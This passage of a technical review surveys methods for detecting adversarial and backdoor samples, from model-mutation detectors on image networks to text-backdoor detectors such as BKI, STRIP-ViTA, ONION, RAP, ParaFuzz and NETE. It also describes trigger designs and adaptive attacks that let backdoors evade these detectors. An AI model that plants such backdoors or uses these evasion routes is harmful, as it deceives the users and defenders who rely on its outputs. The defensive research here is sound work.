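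| Operator | MNIST: detected | Mutants used | False alarms | CIFAR-10: detected | Mutants used | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 96.4% | 74.1 | 10.3% | 90.6% | 86.1 | 26.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 75.5 | 9.2% | 85.5% | 121.7 | 20.7% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 105.4 | 7.1% | 74.8% | 176.2 | 18.4% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 145.3 | 5.3% | 56.6% | 303 | 15.4% |

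Activation inverse detected the most adversarial samples but raised the most false alarms. It classified 89.7 per cent of normal images correctly on MNIST and only 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, so it wrongly flagged about one normal CIFAR-10 image in four. This is unsurprising because the threshold lies just above the average rate for normal images, and many individual images will exceed it. When Wang and colleagues doubled and tripled the threshold on CIFAR-10, there were fewer false alarms, but the detector missed more adversarial samples and needed more mutants.

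The higher detection rates therefore exaggerate the improvement over the May method, because that method had far fewer false alarms. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison because it covers all thresholds. Wang and colleagues report it for both methods on ten combinations of dataset and image type. Activation inverse scored higher than disturbing the picture on six of the ten and lower on four. On CIFAR-10, it was clearly better against C&W (0.926 against 0.839) and clearly worse against the black-box attack (0.874 against 0.925). On these images, access to the weights helped with some attacks but not in general.

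### The cost with stored mutants

Making a mutant takes far longer than using one, mainly because the defender has to check its accuracy. With activation inverse, one acceptable mutant took 6.2 seconds on MNIST and 16.1 seconds on CIFAR-10. Running an image through a finished mutant took 0.7 and 0.3 milliseconds. If *n* is the number of mutants needed, *c*<sub>g</sub> the time to make one and *c*<sub>f</sub> the time to run one, then checking *m* images with a stored set takes

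$$C(m) = m \cdot n \cdot c_f + n \cdot c_g$$

The time in the second term is spent only once. Making a full set of 500 mutants would take about 52 minutes for MNIST and a little over two hours for CIFAR-10. After that, Wang and colleagues say, the detector can check an image within 0.1 seconds on a single machine, and faster if several mutants run at once.

That figure fits the roughly 70 mutants in the paper's time estimate for activation inverse. Normal images usually need more, as the paper acknowledges. At 320 mutants and 0.7 milliseconds each, accepting a digit as normal takes about 0.22 seconds. Most traffic is normal, so the average time per image in service would be closer to this figure than to the time needed to catch an attack.

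### Honest mistakes look like attacks

Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as adversarial, even if nobody has tampered with it. The detector cannot distinguish tampered images from ordinary misclassified ones either. Ordinary misclassified digits had an average label change rate of 32.53 per cent, higher than that of C&W samples.

This is useful for catching errors of any kind, but a defender looking for attackers would still have to work out which alarms came from attacks. GoogLeNet misclassified about 950 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and many of these would raise alarms even with no attacker present, in addition to the false alarms on correctly classified images. Wang and colleagues add that the method works best on accurate models, because their label change rates for normal and adversarial images are further apart.

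### Adversarial images far from the boundary

If adversarial samples can be detected because they lie near the boundary, an attacker should be able to hide them by pushing them further past it. Two later studies tested versions of this idea, using the model's confidence as a proxy for distance from the boundary, which is hard to measure in a deep network.

In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) re-ran the detector on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, with at most 100 mutants per image. It caught 74.74 per cent of adversarial samples on CIFAR-10 and 44.79 per cent on SVHN. When they selected 500 adversarial samples that the model classified with confidence above 0.9, detection fell to 58.7 and 32.55 per cent respectively, as the hypothesis predicts.

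The limit of 100 mutants probably accounts for part of the low detection rates. Chen and colleagues also set the half-width to a tenth of the threshold, which means the test needs at least 15 label changes to flag an image. When they lowered the limit to 20 mutants, the detector caught almost no high-confidence samples, but flagging one then required at least 15 of the 20 mutants to disagree with the original model. They were also promoting a rival detector, which replaces the mutants with heavily pruned and retrained networks and still caught 94.30 and 91.70 per cent of the high-confidence samples. They attribute this to the pruned networks' more varied decision boundaries, but retraining requires training data that a user of a downloaded model may not have.

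Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software*, measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes and how often the label changed when they switched off random neurons (dropout). Existing attacks produced images with narrow gaps. On NIN, a CIFAR-10 network, the gap averaged 0.95 for normal images and below 0.1 for images from each of four attacks.

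They then used a genetic algorithm to create images that break the usual pattern. Starting from normal images, it bred variants for up to 50 rounds, favouring those closest to a chosen combination of gap and stability. The results included adversarial samples with a wide gap and a stable label, and correctly classified images with a narrow gap. The table shows how often Wang and colleagues' detector correctly sorted images into normal and adversarial.

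| Network | Usual images | Unusual images | Unusual images, if the gap alone decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 97.0% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| NIN | 97.5% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 98.5% | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| MobileNet | 86.5% | 54.9% | 19.0% |

The last column, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' image counts, gives the score of a hypothetical detector that flags every image with a narrow gap and clears every image with a wide one. The mutation detector scored almost the same on NIN and ResNet-20, which suggests that the label change rate on these two networks mostly reflected the model's confidence. The match could be a coincidence, since the success rates are not broken down by type of image. On MobileNet, the label change rate evidently reflected something more than confidence.

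Mutation may not be worth the effort against ordinary attacks. In all 16 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the probability gap from a single run of the model separated normal from adversarial images better than 50 or 100 runs with dropout. Dropout is not the same as mutating weights, so this result may not apply to Wang and colleagues' detector, but they did not compare it with the model's confidence alone.

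The unusual images show that adversarial samples are not always fragile, though the common attacks of 2018 mostly produced fragile ones. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that backdoor samples lie farther from the boundary and so keep their label under mutations that change the labels of normal images.

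## 2020 to 2022: backdoored images resist mutation

Jin and colleagues found that backdoor samples resist mutation better than clean ones, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result for adversarial samples. They first posted their paper in June 2020 and revised it in 2022 under the title *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* Two of them, Ming Fan and Ting Liu, later worked on BDMMT.

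They attribute the reversal to distance from the decision boundary. Adversarial samples lie just past the boundary, but a trigger has to work on every picture, including those that start far from the target class. It therefore needs a strong effect, which moves most pictures well inside that class.

### An illustration with three margins

The toy model of random score shifts from the previous section also shows why the strength of the mutation matters. Here the gap between the top two classes is the margin *m*, with invented values, and the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The label flips if a shift reduces the gap by more than *m*, which happens with probability

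$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Kind of input | Margin | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Clean | 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 44% |
| Backdoor | 10 | 0% | 2% | 31% |

At σ = 1 only the adversarial sample flips often, so the clean and backdoor samples look alike. At σ = 5 the clean sample flips about twelve times as often as the backdoor sample. At σ = 20 all three flip often, and the difference between the clean and backdoor samples shrinks. A defender looking for backdoor samples therefore needs stronger mutations than one looking for adversarial samples, but not so strong that they wreck the model.

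In the toy model, an input can change label at most half the time, because there is only one other class and the shifts are centred on zero. A real network with dozens of classes has no such limit, and Jin and colleagues made most clean samples change label.

### The two-stage test

Jin and colleagues combined both kinds of detection:

1. Run the input through mutants with a low level of noise. If its label changes often, flag it as adversarial.
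2. Otherwise, run it through mutants with a high level of noise. If its label rarely changes, flag it as a backdoor sample. If it changes often, accept the input as clean.

Both stages use Wang and colleagues' sequential test, with the two verdicts swapped in the second. A defender who is sure the model has no backdoor can run only the first stage, and one worried only about backdoors can run only the second. When both run, either stage can wrongly flag a clean input.

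Each stage has 100 mutants. Jin and colleagues made them by Gaussian fuzzing of the network's fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from all neurons in the previous layer. They set the spread of the noise to the largest weight in these layers multiplied by a factor. In the first stage, this factor was 0.3 for the network that reads digits, 0.35 for the one that reads traffic signs and 0.2 for the one that recognises faces. In the second stage, it was 0.65 for all three. They call these factors mutation rates, although they control the strength of the noise rather than the share of weights it changes.

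They found the settings by experiment, balancing missed backdoor samples against false alarms. A defender who has never seen the trigger cannot count the backdoor samples she misses, so she would have to choose the noise level with less information. The same second-stage setting worked for three very different networks, which is mildly reassuring.

### Four backdoored networks

| Task | Classes | Weights | Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
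|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 0.41 million | White square, 4 × 4 pixels | 100% | 99.11% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 0.57 million | White square, 5 × 5 pixels | 97.44% | 96.51% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 83 | 122 million | Coloured square | 100% | 95.27% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 83 | 122 million | Watermark across the image | 99.89% | 94.76% |

For the digit network, Jin and colleagues put the white square on 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and made "1" the target class. They ran 500 clean, 500 adversarial and 500 backdoor samples through the mutants. With low noise, the adversarial samples changed label in many mutants, while the clean and backdoor samples were stable. With high noise, most clean samples changed label, while the backdoor samples largely kept theirs.

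The same paper adapts three other detectors of adversarial samples to backdoors. The activation space detector trains a small classifier on each layer to predict the label. Malicious inputs tend to resemble their true class in the early layers and the wrong class in the later ones, so the predictions switch abruptly. Kernel density estimation measures how close an input's values in the last hidden layer are to those of clean inputs with the same label. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances to the nearest such inputs in several late layers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each detector, with mutation's result on adversarial samples from the C&W attack for comparison.

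| Network and trigger | Mutation, C&W | Mutation, backdoor | Activation space, backdoor | Kernel density, backdoor | LID, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, square | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| Signs, square | 0.939 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark | 0.849 | 0.808 | 0.957 | 0.709 | 0.759 |

Mutation was more accurate on backdoor samples than on adversarial ones in only one of the four cases, the faces with a coloured square, although the abstract claims higher accuracy on backdoor samples. Jin and colleagues report that mutation detects 80 to 90 per cent of backdoor samples and suggest that the ones it misses lie closer to the decision boundary.

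They also tried two subtler backdoors on each dataset, one that gives every image its own trigger and one that hides the trigger in the poisoned training images. Mutation scored between 0.88 and 0.99 on digits and signs, but only 0.658 on faces with image-specific triggers, where detection in activation space scored 0.935. Mutation was never the best method in the paper's ten backdoor tests, and it was the worst in five.

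Mutation was also the slowest of the four methods. Checking one image took 230 to 437 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 to 7.8 for an ordinary classification and 1.8 to 206 for the other detectors. All four methods use the model's internals and a supply of clean samples, so mutation doesn't need less access than the others. These experiments show that mutation can separate backdoored images from clean ones, but they give little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

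### A few strong neurons

Wei and colleagues offer another explanation for the reversal in their paper on BDMMT. Certain neurons quickly learn the trigger's features, and whenever the trigger appears they drive the model to the target class with high probability. A clean prediction depends on many more neurons, so a mutation that changes random neurons will probably miss the few that respond to the trigger but change some of those behind the clean prediction.

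This can't be the whole explanation for the images. Jin and colleagues describe adding noise to the fully connected layers as a whole, so it should reach the trigger's neurons there too. Those neurons would have to drive the prediction strongly enough that the noise doesn't change it; in other words, backdoor samples would have to have a large margin.

A prediction isn't fragile just because it relies on many neurons, either. Suppose a margin of 10 comes either from one neuron or from 100 neurons contributing 0.1 each, and noise changes each contribution independently with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The margin then has a standard deviation of 2 with one neuron but only 0.2 with 100, because most of the errors cancel out. The prediction that relies on one neuron is therefore less stable. So the explanation requires the trigger's neurons to be strong, and their small number helps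 only if the mutations usually miss them.

Jin and colleagues never identify these neurons, so their label changes and detection scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Wei and colleagues' comparison of 100 clean and 100 backdoor film reviews doesn't test it either, because it shows a difference in sensitivity but not its cause.

In the closest thing to a test in their paper, Jin and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with dropout in the fully connected layers, with mixed results. Backdoor samples still stood out on traffic signs and faces but not on digits. They suggest that the backdoor in the small digit network occupies only a few neurons, so dropout disrupts it as easily as it disrupts a clean prediction. Wei and colleagues argue the opposite, that backdoors are robust because they involve a small number of neurons.

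Network size alone would not resolve this, since dropout at a given rate removes the same share of neurons from a large network as from a small one. If dropout switches off half the neurons, a backdoor that depends on a single neuron fails half the time in a network of any size. A backdoor that needs any one of ten neurons to trigger the target class fails about once in a thousand. The results on faces may therefore mean that large networks store a backdoor in many interchangeable neurons, but this is also a guess, since nobody counted them.

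*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports a more direct experiment on one ordinary and two backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10. It searches for the changes to each network's neurons that cause the most errors on clean pictures. The backdoored networks assigned most of the misclassified pictures to the target class despite the pictures carrying no trigger, a much higher proportion than in the ordinary network. This is good evidence that particular neurons carry the backdoor, but it doesn't show that those neurons are few or that clean predictions depend on more neurons.

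### Measuring the distance

The distance explanation has more direct support. In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much random noise it takes to change an image's label, a quantity called the certified radius. They compared 200 clean images with 200 backdoor images for each of six triggers on five datasets.

Backdoored images had a larger average radius than clean images in 29 of the 30 comparisons. When the trigger was a white square on CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.875 for backdoored images and 0.015 for clean ones. The exception was a nearly invisible trigger on traffic signs, where the average was 0.239 for backdoored images and 0.308 for clean ones.

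Jin and colleagues' work with altered images is consistent with this. Two existing defences, which add noise to a picture or smooth it to undo an adversarial change, failed against backdoors because the triggered pictures kept their wrong label. However, all these measurements concern changes to the picture, and Rajabi and colleagues did not mutate any models. An input that tolerates noise in its pixels may not tolerate noise in the model's weights.

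### Clean images may drift to the target class

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, propose a third cause. They looked for poisoned images in a training set by switching on dropout in a model trained on it. On CIFAR-10, at a suitable dropout rate, about 80 per cent of predictions changed class for clean images, but hardly any did for backdoor images. Almost all the clean images whose predictions changed were then classified as the target class.

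Training leaves some paths through the network biased toward a particular class, which Li and colleagues call neuron bias. In a backdoored model, this is usually the target class. Dropout removes the details that identify a clean image, so the model predicts the class it is biased toward. The model already assigns backdoor images to the target class, so their predictions don't change.

As evidence, they compare the internal features of a clean image and its triggered version. The features differ clearly without dropout but become almost identical with it. This illustration is striking, but it comes from one network. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, most of the clean images whose predicted class changed went to a class other than the target.

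If this account is right, clean images that belong to the target class should also keep their label, and a detector could wrongly flag them as backdoor samples. Such samples would make up about a tenth of clean inputs in a balanced ten-class task, but about half in a balanced two-class task such as sentiment analysis. The fairest comparison is therefore between backdoor samples and clean samples from the target class. Jin and colleagues do not report their clean samples by class, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference would remain.

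### When the pattern should fail

A weakly learned backdoor gives its samples a smaller margin. In the toy model, a backdoor sample with a margin of 3 flips exactly as often as the clean one. An attacker can try to shrink the margin by leaving the correct label on some triggered training images, so that the model learns a less certain rule.

Rajabi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a detector that measures distance from the boundary. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the detection rate with the share of clean samples accepted. When they gave half of the triggered images the correct label, the score for the white square fell from 0.77 to 0.16, but the scores for four of the other five triggers stayed at 0.80 or above. They consider the attack impractical because its success rate drops, but with the white square it still succeeded 71 per cent of the time, which could be enough for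 an attacker who can try repeatedly.

A low success rate does not always protect a backdoor from detection by mutation. The hidden-trigger backdoor in Jin and colleagues' digit network worked only 78 per cent of the time, yet mutation detected it with an area under the curve of 0.990.

Clean inputs that the model classifies with very high confidence raise false alarms, because they keep their label as backdoor samples do. They are more common in some datasets than in others. Rajabi and colleagues measured an average radius of 0.308 for clean traffic signs, about twenty times that of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, which is why the nearly invisible trigger had the smaller radius.

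An attacker can also train the model so that its predictions on clean pictures are harder to change. A small amount of this training lowered the detector's score for one trigger from 0.91 to 0.74 and reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. A large amount lowered the scores further, but the model then classified at most 40 per cent of clean pictures correctly, so a user would probably reject it. Rajabi and colleagues add that the user can restore detection by resetting the threshold with clean samples run through the altered model.

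Triggers that resemble ordinary content are also hard to detect. On a collection of flower photographs, the same detector scored only 0.08 against the white square, which Rajabi and colleagues attribute to the white flowers in the clean pictures. Jin and colleagues did not test mutation against attackers who design their backdoor to evade the detector, leaving that to future work.

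## 2019 to 2025: detectors that change the text and leave the model alone

A defender can also look for triggers by editing the text and leaving the classifier unchanged, which avoids making and storing mutants. Jin and colleagues found that backdoor samples in images keep their labels under disturbances that change a clean sample's label, and several of these detectors rely on the same pattern.

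### BKI: finding the trigger word in the training data

Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, introduced a way to remove poisoned texts from a training set. They designed backdoor keyword identification (BKI) for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time. After word *i*, the network holds a list of numbers *h*<sub>i</sub>, the hidden state, which summarises the text so far. BKI has four steps:

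1. Score each word by how much the hidden state changes when the network reads it, plus how much the final hidden state changes when the defender deletes it.
2. Keep the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords.
3. For each pair of keyword and label, record how many texts produced it and its average score.
4. Pick the most suspicious keyword, delete every text that has it among its keywords, and train a new model on the rest.

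For a text of *l* words, the score in the first step is

$$f(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_\infty + \lVert h_l - h'_{l,i} \rVert_\infty$$

where *h′*<sub>l,i</sub> is the final hidden state without word *i*, and the double bars with ∞ stand for the largest absolute change in any single number. The fourth step ranks the keywords by

$$g = \bar{f} \times \log_{10} c \times \log_{10} \frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{c}$$

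Here *f̄* is the keyword's average score, *c* the number of texts that produced it and *n* the size of the training set. With 25,000 reviews, the product of the two logarithms is 0 for a keyword from one review, 4.3 for five reviews and 11.1 for 500. A word that scores very high in only a few texts therefore rarely ranks first.

Chen and Dai poisoned each of four datasets with six trigger sentences, one at a time, adding 2 to 4 per cent poisoned texts. In all 24 cases, BKI removed at least 91 per cent of the poisoned texts, and at least 90 per cent of the texts it removed were poisoned. For the trigger "time flies like an arrow", it picked "flies" in three datasets and "arrow" in the fourth. After retraining on film reviews, the triggers still produced the target class 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but these models also misclassify about 13 per cent of ordinary reviews, so the backdoor may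 account for little of that.

BKI always deletes some texts, even from a clean training set. In four tests on clean sets, it removed 0.9 to 6.9 per cent of the texts, and on newsgroup posts the model's accuracy fell from 81.6 to 78.6 per cent. It works without trusted clean data but needs the poisoned training set, which the user of a downloaded model doesn't have.

### STRIP-ViTA: how unsure the model is about damaged copies

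Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended their image detector STRIP to text and audio in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, calling the new version STRIP-ViTA. STRIP-ViTA makes 100 copies of the incoming text and replaces a random 70 per cent of the words in each with the most distinctive words from clean texts. Most copies of a clean review then contain conflicting evidence, which moves the classifier's probabilities toward the middle. If the trigger survives in a copy, the classifier should still give the target class a probability near 1.

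The detector measures this with entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_k p_{n,k} \log_2 p_{n,k}$$

Here *p*<sub>n,k</sub> is the probability of class *k* for copy *n*, and *N* is the number of copies. A copy with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.97. The detector flags a text if *H* is at or below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold by running clean samples through the same procedure and choosing the value that would flag, say, 3 per cent of them.

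Gao and colleagues describe *H* as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each copy. If the classifier gave half the copies a 99 per cent probability of being positive and the other half a 99 per cent probability of being negative, *H* would still be 0.08, and the detector would flag the text even though half of its copies had changed label.

On film reviews, STRIP-ViTA missed 10.3 per cent of backdoor samples at a false positive rate of 3 per cent. The miss rate fell to 2.05 per cent when Gao and colleagues took replacement words only from reviews of the opposite sentiment. When the false positive rate was lowered to 0.5 per cent, this improved version missed 19.9 per cent.

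These triggers were also easy to preserve, because each had seven words scattered through a 100-word review. At least one of the seven survives in about 92 per cent of copies, compared with 30 per cent for a one-word trigger.

The defender needs clean samples and the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so STRIP-ViTA also works on a classifier behind an online service.

### ONION: words that do not fit

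Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used a separate language model to find inserted words. A language model estimates the probability of each word from the words before it. Perplexity condenses these estimates into one number, which is high when the text is improbable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

ONION computes the perplexity *p*<sub>0</sub> of the full text, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity *p*<sub>i</sub> of the remaining text. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the suspicion score of word *i* as *f*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>. A large fall in perplexity means the text reads much better without the word.

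Take the sentence "The film was cf very good", with invented probabilities for each word in turn.

| Text | Word probabilities | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was cf very good | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.00001, 0.005, 0.1 | 89 | – |
| Without "cf" | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 | 14 | 75 |
| Without "very" | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.00001, 0.002 | 166 | −77 |
| Without "good" | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.00001, 0.005 | 138 | −49 |

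"cf" raises the perplexity in two ways, because it is very improbable itself and it makes the next word less probable. Deleting "very" raises the perplexity, mainly because "cf" then makes up a larger share of the sentence. With a threshold of, say, 20, ONION deletes only "cf" and passes "The film was very good" to the classifier.

ONION is therefore mainly a repair method, though it can also serve as a detector. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) calculates perplexity with the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 and treats a large change as the sign of a backdoor sample. The defender only needs to be able to run the classifier, but has to choose a threshold. *WeDef* (2022) held back labelled data to tune the threshold. A 200-word review also takes 201 perplexity calculations.

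### RAP: a rare word that lowers confidence

In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) insert one specially trained word and check whether the model's confidence falls. They first tested how completely a trigger controls a BERT classifier by putting the trigger "cf" into strings of random words. Two backdoored models still assigned over 99 per cent of these strings to the target class. If the surrounding text matters so little, adding one more word should hardly change the model's output.

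The defender picks a class to protect, such as "not spam", because an attacker will probably target it. She then chooses a rare word *r* and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word at the model's input. The rest of the model stays unchanged, so texts without *r* get the same predictions as before. Let Δ(*x*) be the fall in the protected class's probability when *r* goes in front of text *x*. Training minimises

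$$L = \text{average of } \max(0,\; c_{\text{low}} - \Delta(x)) + \max(0,\; \Delta(x) - c_{\text{up}})$$

over clean samples of the protected class. The first term pushes the fall above a lower limit, such as 0.1. The second keeps it below an upper limit, because a very strong word might also change the predictions for backdoor samples.

At run time, the detector classifies each text without *r*. If the result is the protected class, it adds *r* and classifies the text again. It raises an alarm if the probability of the protected class falls by less than a threshold, which the defender sets using the falls measured on clean samples. With a threshold of 0.05, a clean review whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80 passes, while a text whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 raises an alarm.

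Yang and colleagues compared the three detectors on BERT classifiers with a single trigger word or sentence in each text. The table gives the percentage of backdoor samples that each detector missed, as a range over datasets and attacks. False positive rates were between 0.7 and 1.6 per cent.

| Task and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, rare word | 1.1–48.0 | 3.5–7.7 | 0–0.5 |
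| Reviews, sentence | 1.4–31.0 | 99.2–100 | 0–1.4 |
| Toxic comments, rare word | 10.8–87.9 | 27.2–55.9 | 0–9.7 |
| Toxic comments, sentence | 29.9–82.8 | 93.6–98.7 | 0–0.1 |

STRIP did much worse than in its own tests because it often replaced the only trigger word. ONION missed nearly all sentence triggers because no single word in a natural sentence stands out. It also had trouble with rare-word triggers in toxic comments. Insults are rare words too, so ONION deleted them along with the trigger, and the classifier then labeled the comment harmless.

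RAP's results are excellent, and it needs only two classifications per text. But it also needs the model's weights, to train the embedding, and clean samples of the protected class. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to be as stable on clean samples as on poisoned ones, which Rajabi and colleagues tried with images.

### Why natural triggers are harder to find

Most of these tests used fixed words or sentences as triggers. In 2021, Li and colleagues, among others, developed triggers that blend into the text or spread across it, so editing a few words reveals less. Few of these combinations of detector and trigger have published tests, so much of what follows is inferred from how the detectors work.

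Look-alike characters are the least natural of the four. A language model assigns a low probability to "movie" when one of its letters is Cyrillic, so ONION may well detect it. But the word is part of the sentence, so deleting it can remove meaning along with the trigger, as happened with the insults. Ordinary misspellings also produce similar scores. STRIP has its usual problem with single-word triggers.

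A rule that combines common words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", gives ONION no odd word to delete. STRIP's replacements leave all three words in place in only about 3 per cent of copies, so the rest behave like copies of a clean text. BKI would also work poorly, because the same words appear in many clean reviews, which lowers their average scores. RAP should work better, because it inserts a word in front of the text and leaves the combination intact.

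When a language model writes a new trigger sentence for each text, the poisoned texts share no keyword for BKI to find. The sentences are fluent by design, so their perplexity is low. Replacing 70 per cent of the words probably destroys the pattern of machine-written prose that activates the backdoor, so STRIP classes the damaged copies as clean. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis of RAP still holds if each trigger is drawn from a family of triggers, but they leave defending against such attacks to future work.

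Style transfer spreads the trigger over vocabulary, word order and tone, so deleting archaic words from a Shakespearean text removes part of the style but leaves the sentence structure. In *ParaFuzz* (2023), Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested ONION, STRIP and RAP on film reviews with a style trigger. ONION caught 63.4 per cent of the backdoor samples, but nearly half of its alarms were false. STRIP caught 7.5 per cent and RAP 8.6 per cent. None of the three caught more than 6 per cent against Hidden Killer, an attack that rewrites each text with the same sentence structure.

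RAP's failure on style triggers is hard to interpret. A style survives the insertion of one word, so RAP ought to detect it. But in the same study RAP also did badly against an ordinary rare-word attack on IMDB reviews, catching 11.1 per cent, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported over 99 per cent for the same kind of attack on the same dataset. Yan and colleagues blame the size of the validation set, which RAP uses to train its word and set its threshold. The low scores on style may therefore be due more to RAP's need for clean data than to the style triggers themselves.

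### ParaFuzz: rewriting the whole text

A defender can respond to triggers that spread over a whole text by rewriting the whole text. In ParaFuzz, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, paraphrase each input. They expected a clean text to keep its label, because its meaning stays the same, and a backdoor sample to return to its true class once the paraphrase had removed the trigger. ParaFuzz therefore flags texts whose label changes, whereas STRIP and RAP flag texts whose predictions stay stable.

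Simply asking ChatGPT for a paraphrase often failed because it swapped a few synonyms and kept the trigger's style or structure. Yan and colleagues searched for better prompts with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the useful variants. They scored every prompt on clean samples and on samples with substitute triggers, which a separate tool had recovered from the suspect model. They also kept any prompt that worked on a sample where every earlier prompt had failed. One successful prompt removed a biblical style by asking for text "gossiping like a school girl".

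ParaFuzz had an average F1 score of 0.901 on 24 backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a US government competition, and on three further attacks. ONION averaged 0.803, STRIP 0.363 and RAP 0.119. ONION came close because most of the triggers were inserted characters, words or phrases. Paraphrasing had a much larger advantage over ONION on style triggers (0.896 against 0.577) and on Hidden Killer (0.776 against 0.102), though ParaFuzz still missed a third of the Hidden Killer samples.

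Paraphrasing can also preserve a trigger by treating it as content. ChatGPT turned the meaningless phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" into a remark about a book that fixes your conscience. The method assumes clean samples from both the attacked class and the target class. At run time it needs only the classifier's labels, but preparing the prompt may require access to the model's weights, because tools that recover triggers usually use them.

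### 2025: a detector that never runs the classifier

In September 2025, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, presented a method called NETE that needs neither the suspect model nor extra clean samples. It uses two ordinary language models, one to alter the text and one to judge how probable each version is:

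1. Hide random stretches of one or two words until about 10 per cent of the text is hidden, and let the language model T5 fill the gaps from the context. Repeat this to get *k* altered copies.
2. Use a GPT-2 model to compute the logarithm of the probability of the original text *x* and of each copy *x̃*<sub>i</sub>.
3. Subtract the copies' average from the original's value to get the perturbation discrepancy:

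$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

4. Scale *d* by how widely the copies' values vary, and flag the text if the result is at or below a threshold. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this rule, but the algorithm flags low values.)

Suppose a clean text has a log probability of −40 and its copies average −46, so *d* is 6. A backdoor sample has a log probability of −70 and its copies average −71.5, so *d* is 1.5. With a threshold of 3 and no scaling, the detector flags only the backdoor sample. These numbers are invented, but they differ in the same direction as those Peng and colleagues measured for word, sentence, syntax and style triggers.

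The likely reason is that the words of a normal text fit their context well, so replacing some of them makes the text less probable. GPT-2 already gives a low probability to a text in mock-archaic verse, and T5's replacements can't lower it much further. Peng and colleagues give a similar explanation for why strong styles are easier to detect.

They also interpret *d* as a measure of curvature, that is, how sharply the log probability peaks at the text. For a smooth function *f* and a small random step *z*,

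$$f(x+z) + f(x-z) - 2f(x) \approx z^{T} H z$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. If the components of *z* are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the right-hand side averages to the trace of *H*, the sum of its diagonal entries. If steps in opposite directions have the same average effect, then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H) \approx f(x) - \text{average of } f(x+z)$$

When *f* is the log probability, the right-hand side is *d*. A large *d* means *f* has a sharp peak, and a small *d* means *f* is nearly flat. The derivation is best read as an analogy, because T5 replaces whole words and a word replacement has no opposite.

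The main tests covered COVID-19 news, toxic posts (OLID) and Yelp reviews. Each cell of the table gives the area under the ROC curve for NETE, followed by the area for the log probability of the unaltered text alone.

| Trigger | COVID-19 | OLID | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (three per text) | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.64 |
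| Sentence structure | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| Formal style | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.68 |
| Song lyrics | 0.86 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.42 | 0.91 / 0.73 |
| Poetry | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Shakespeare | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.90 |

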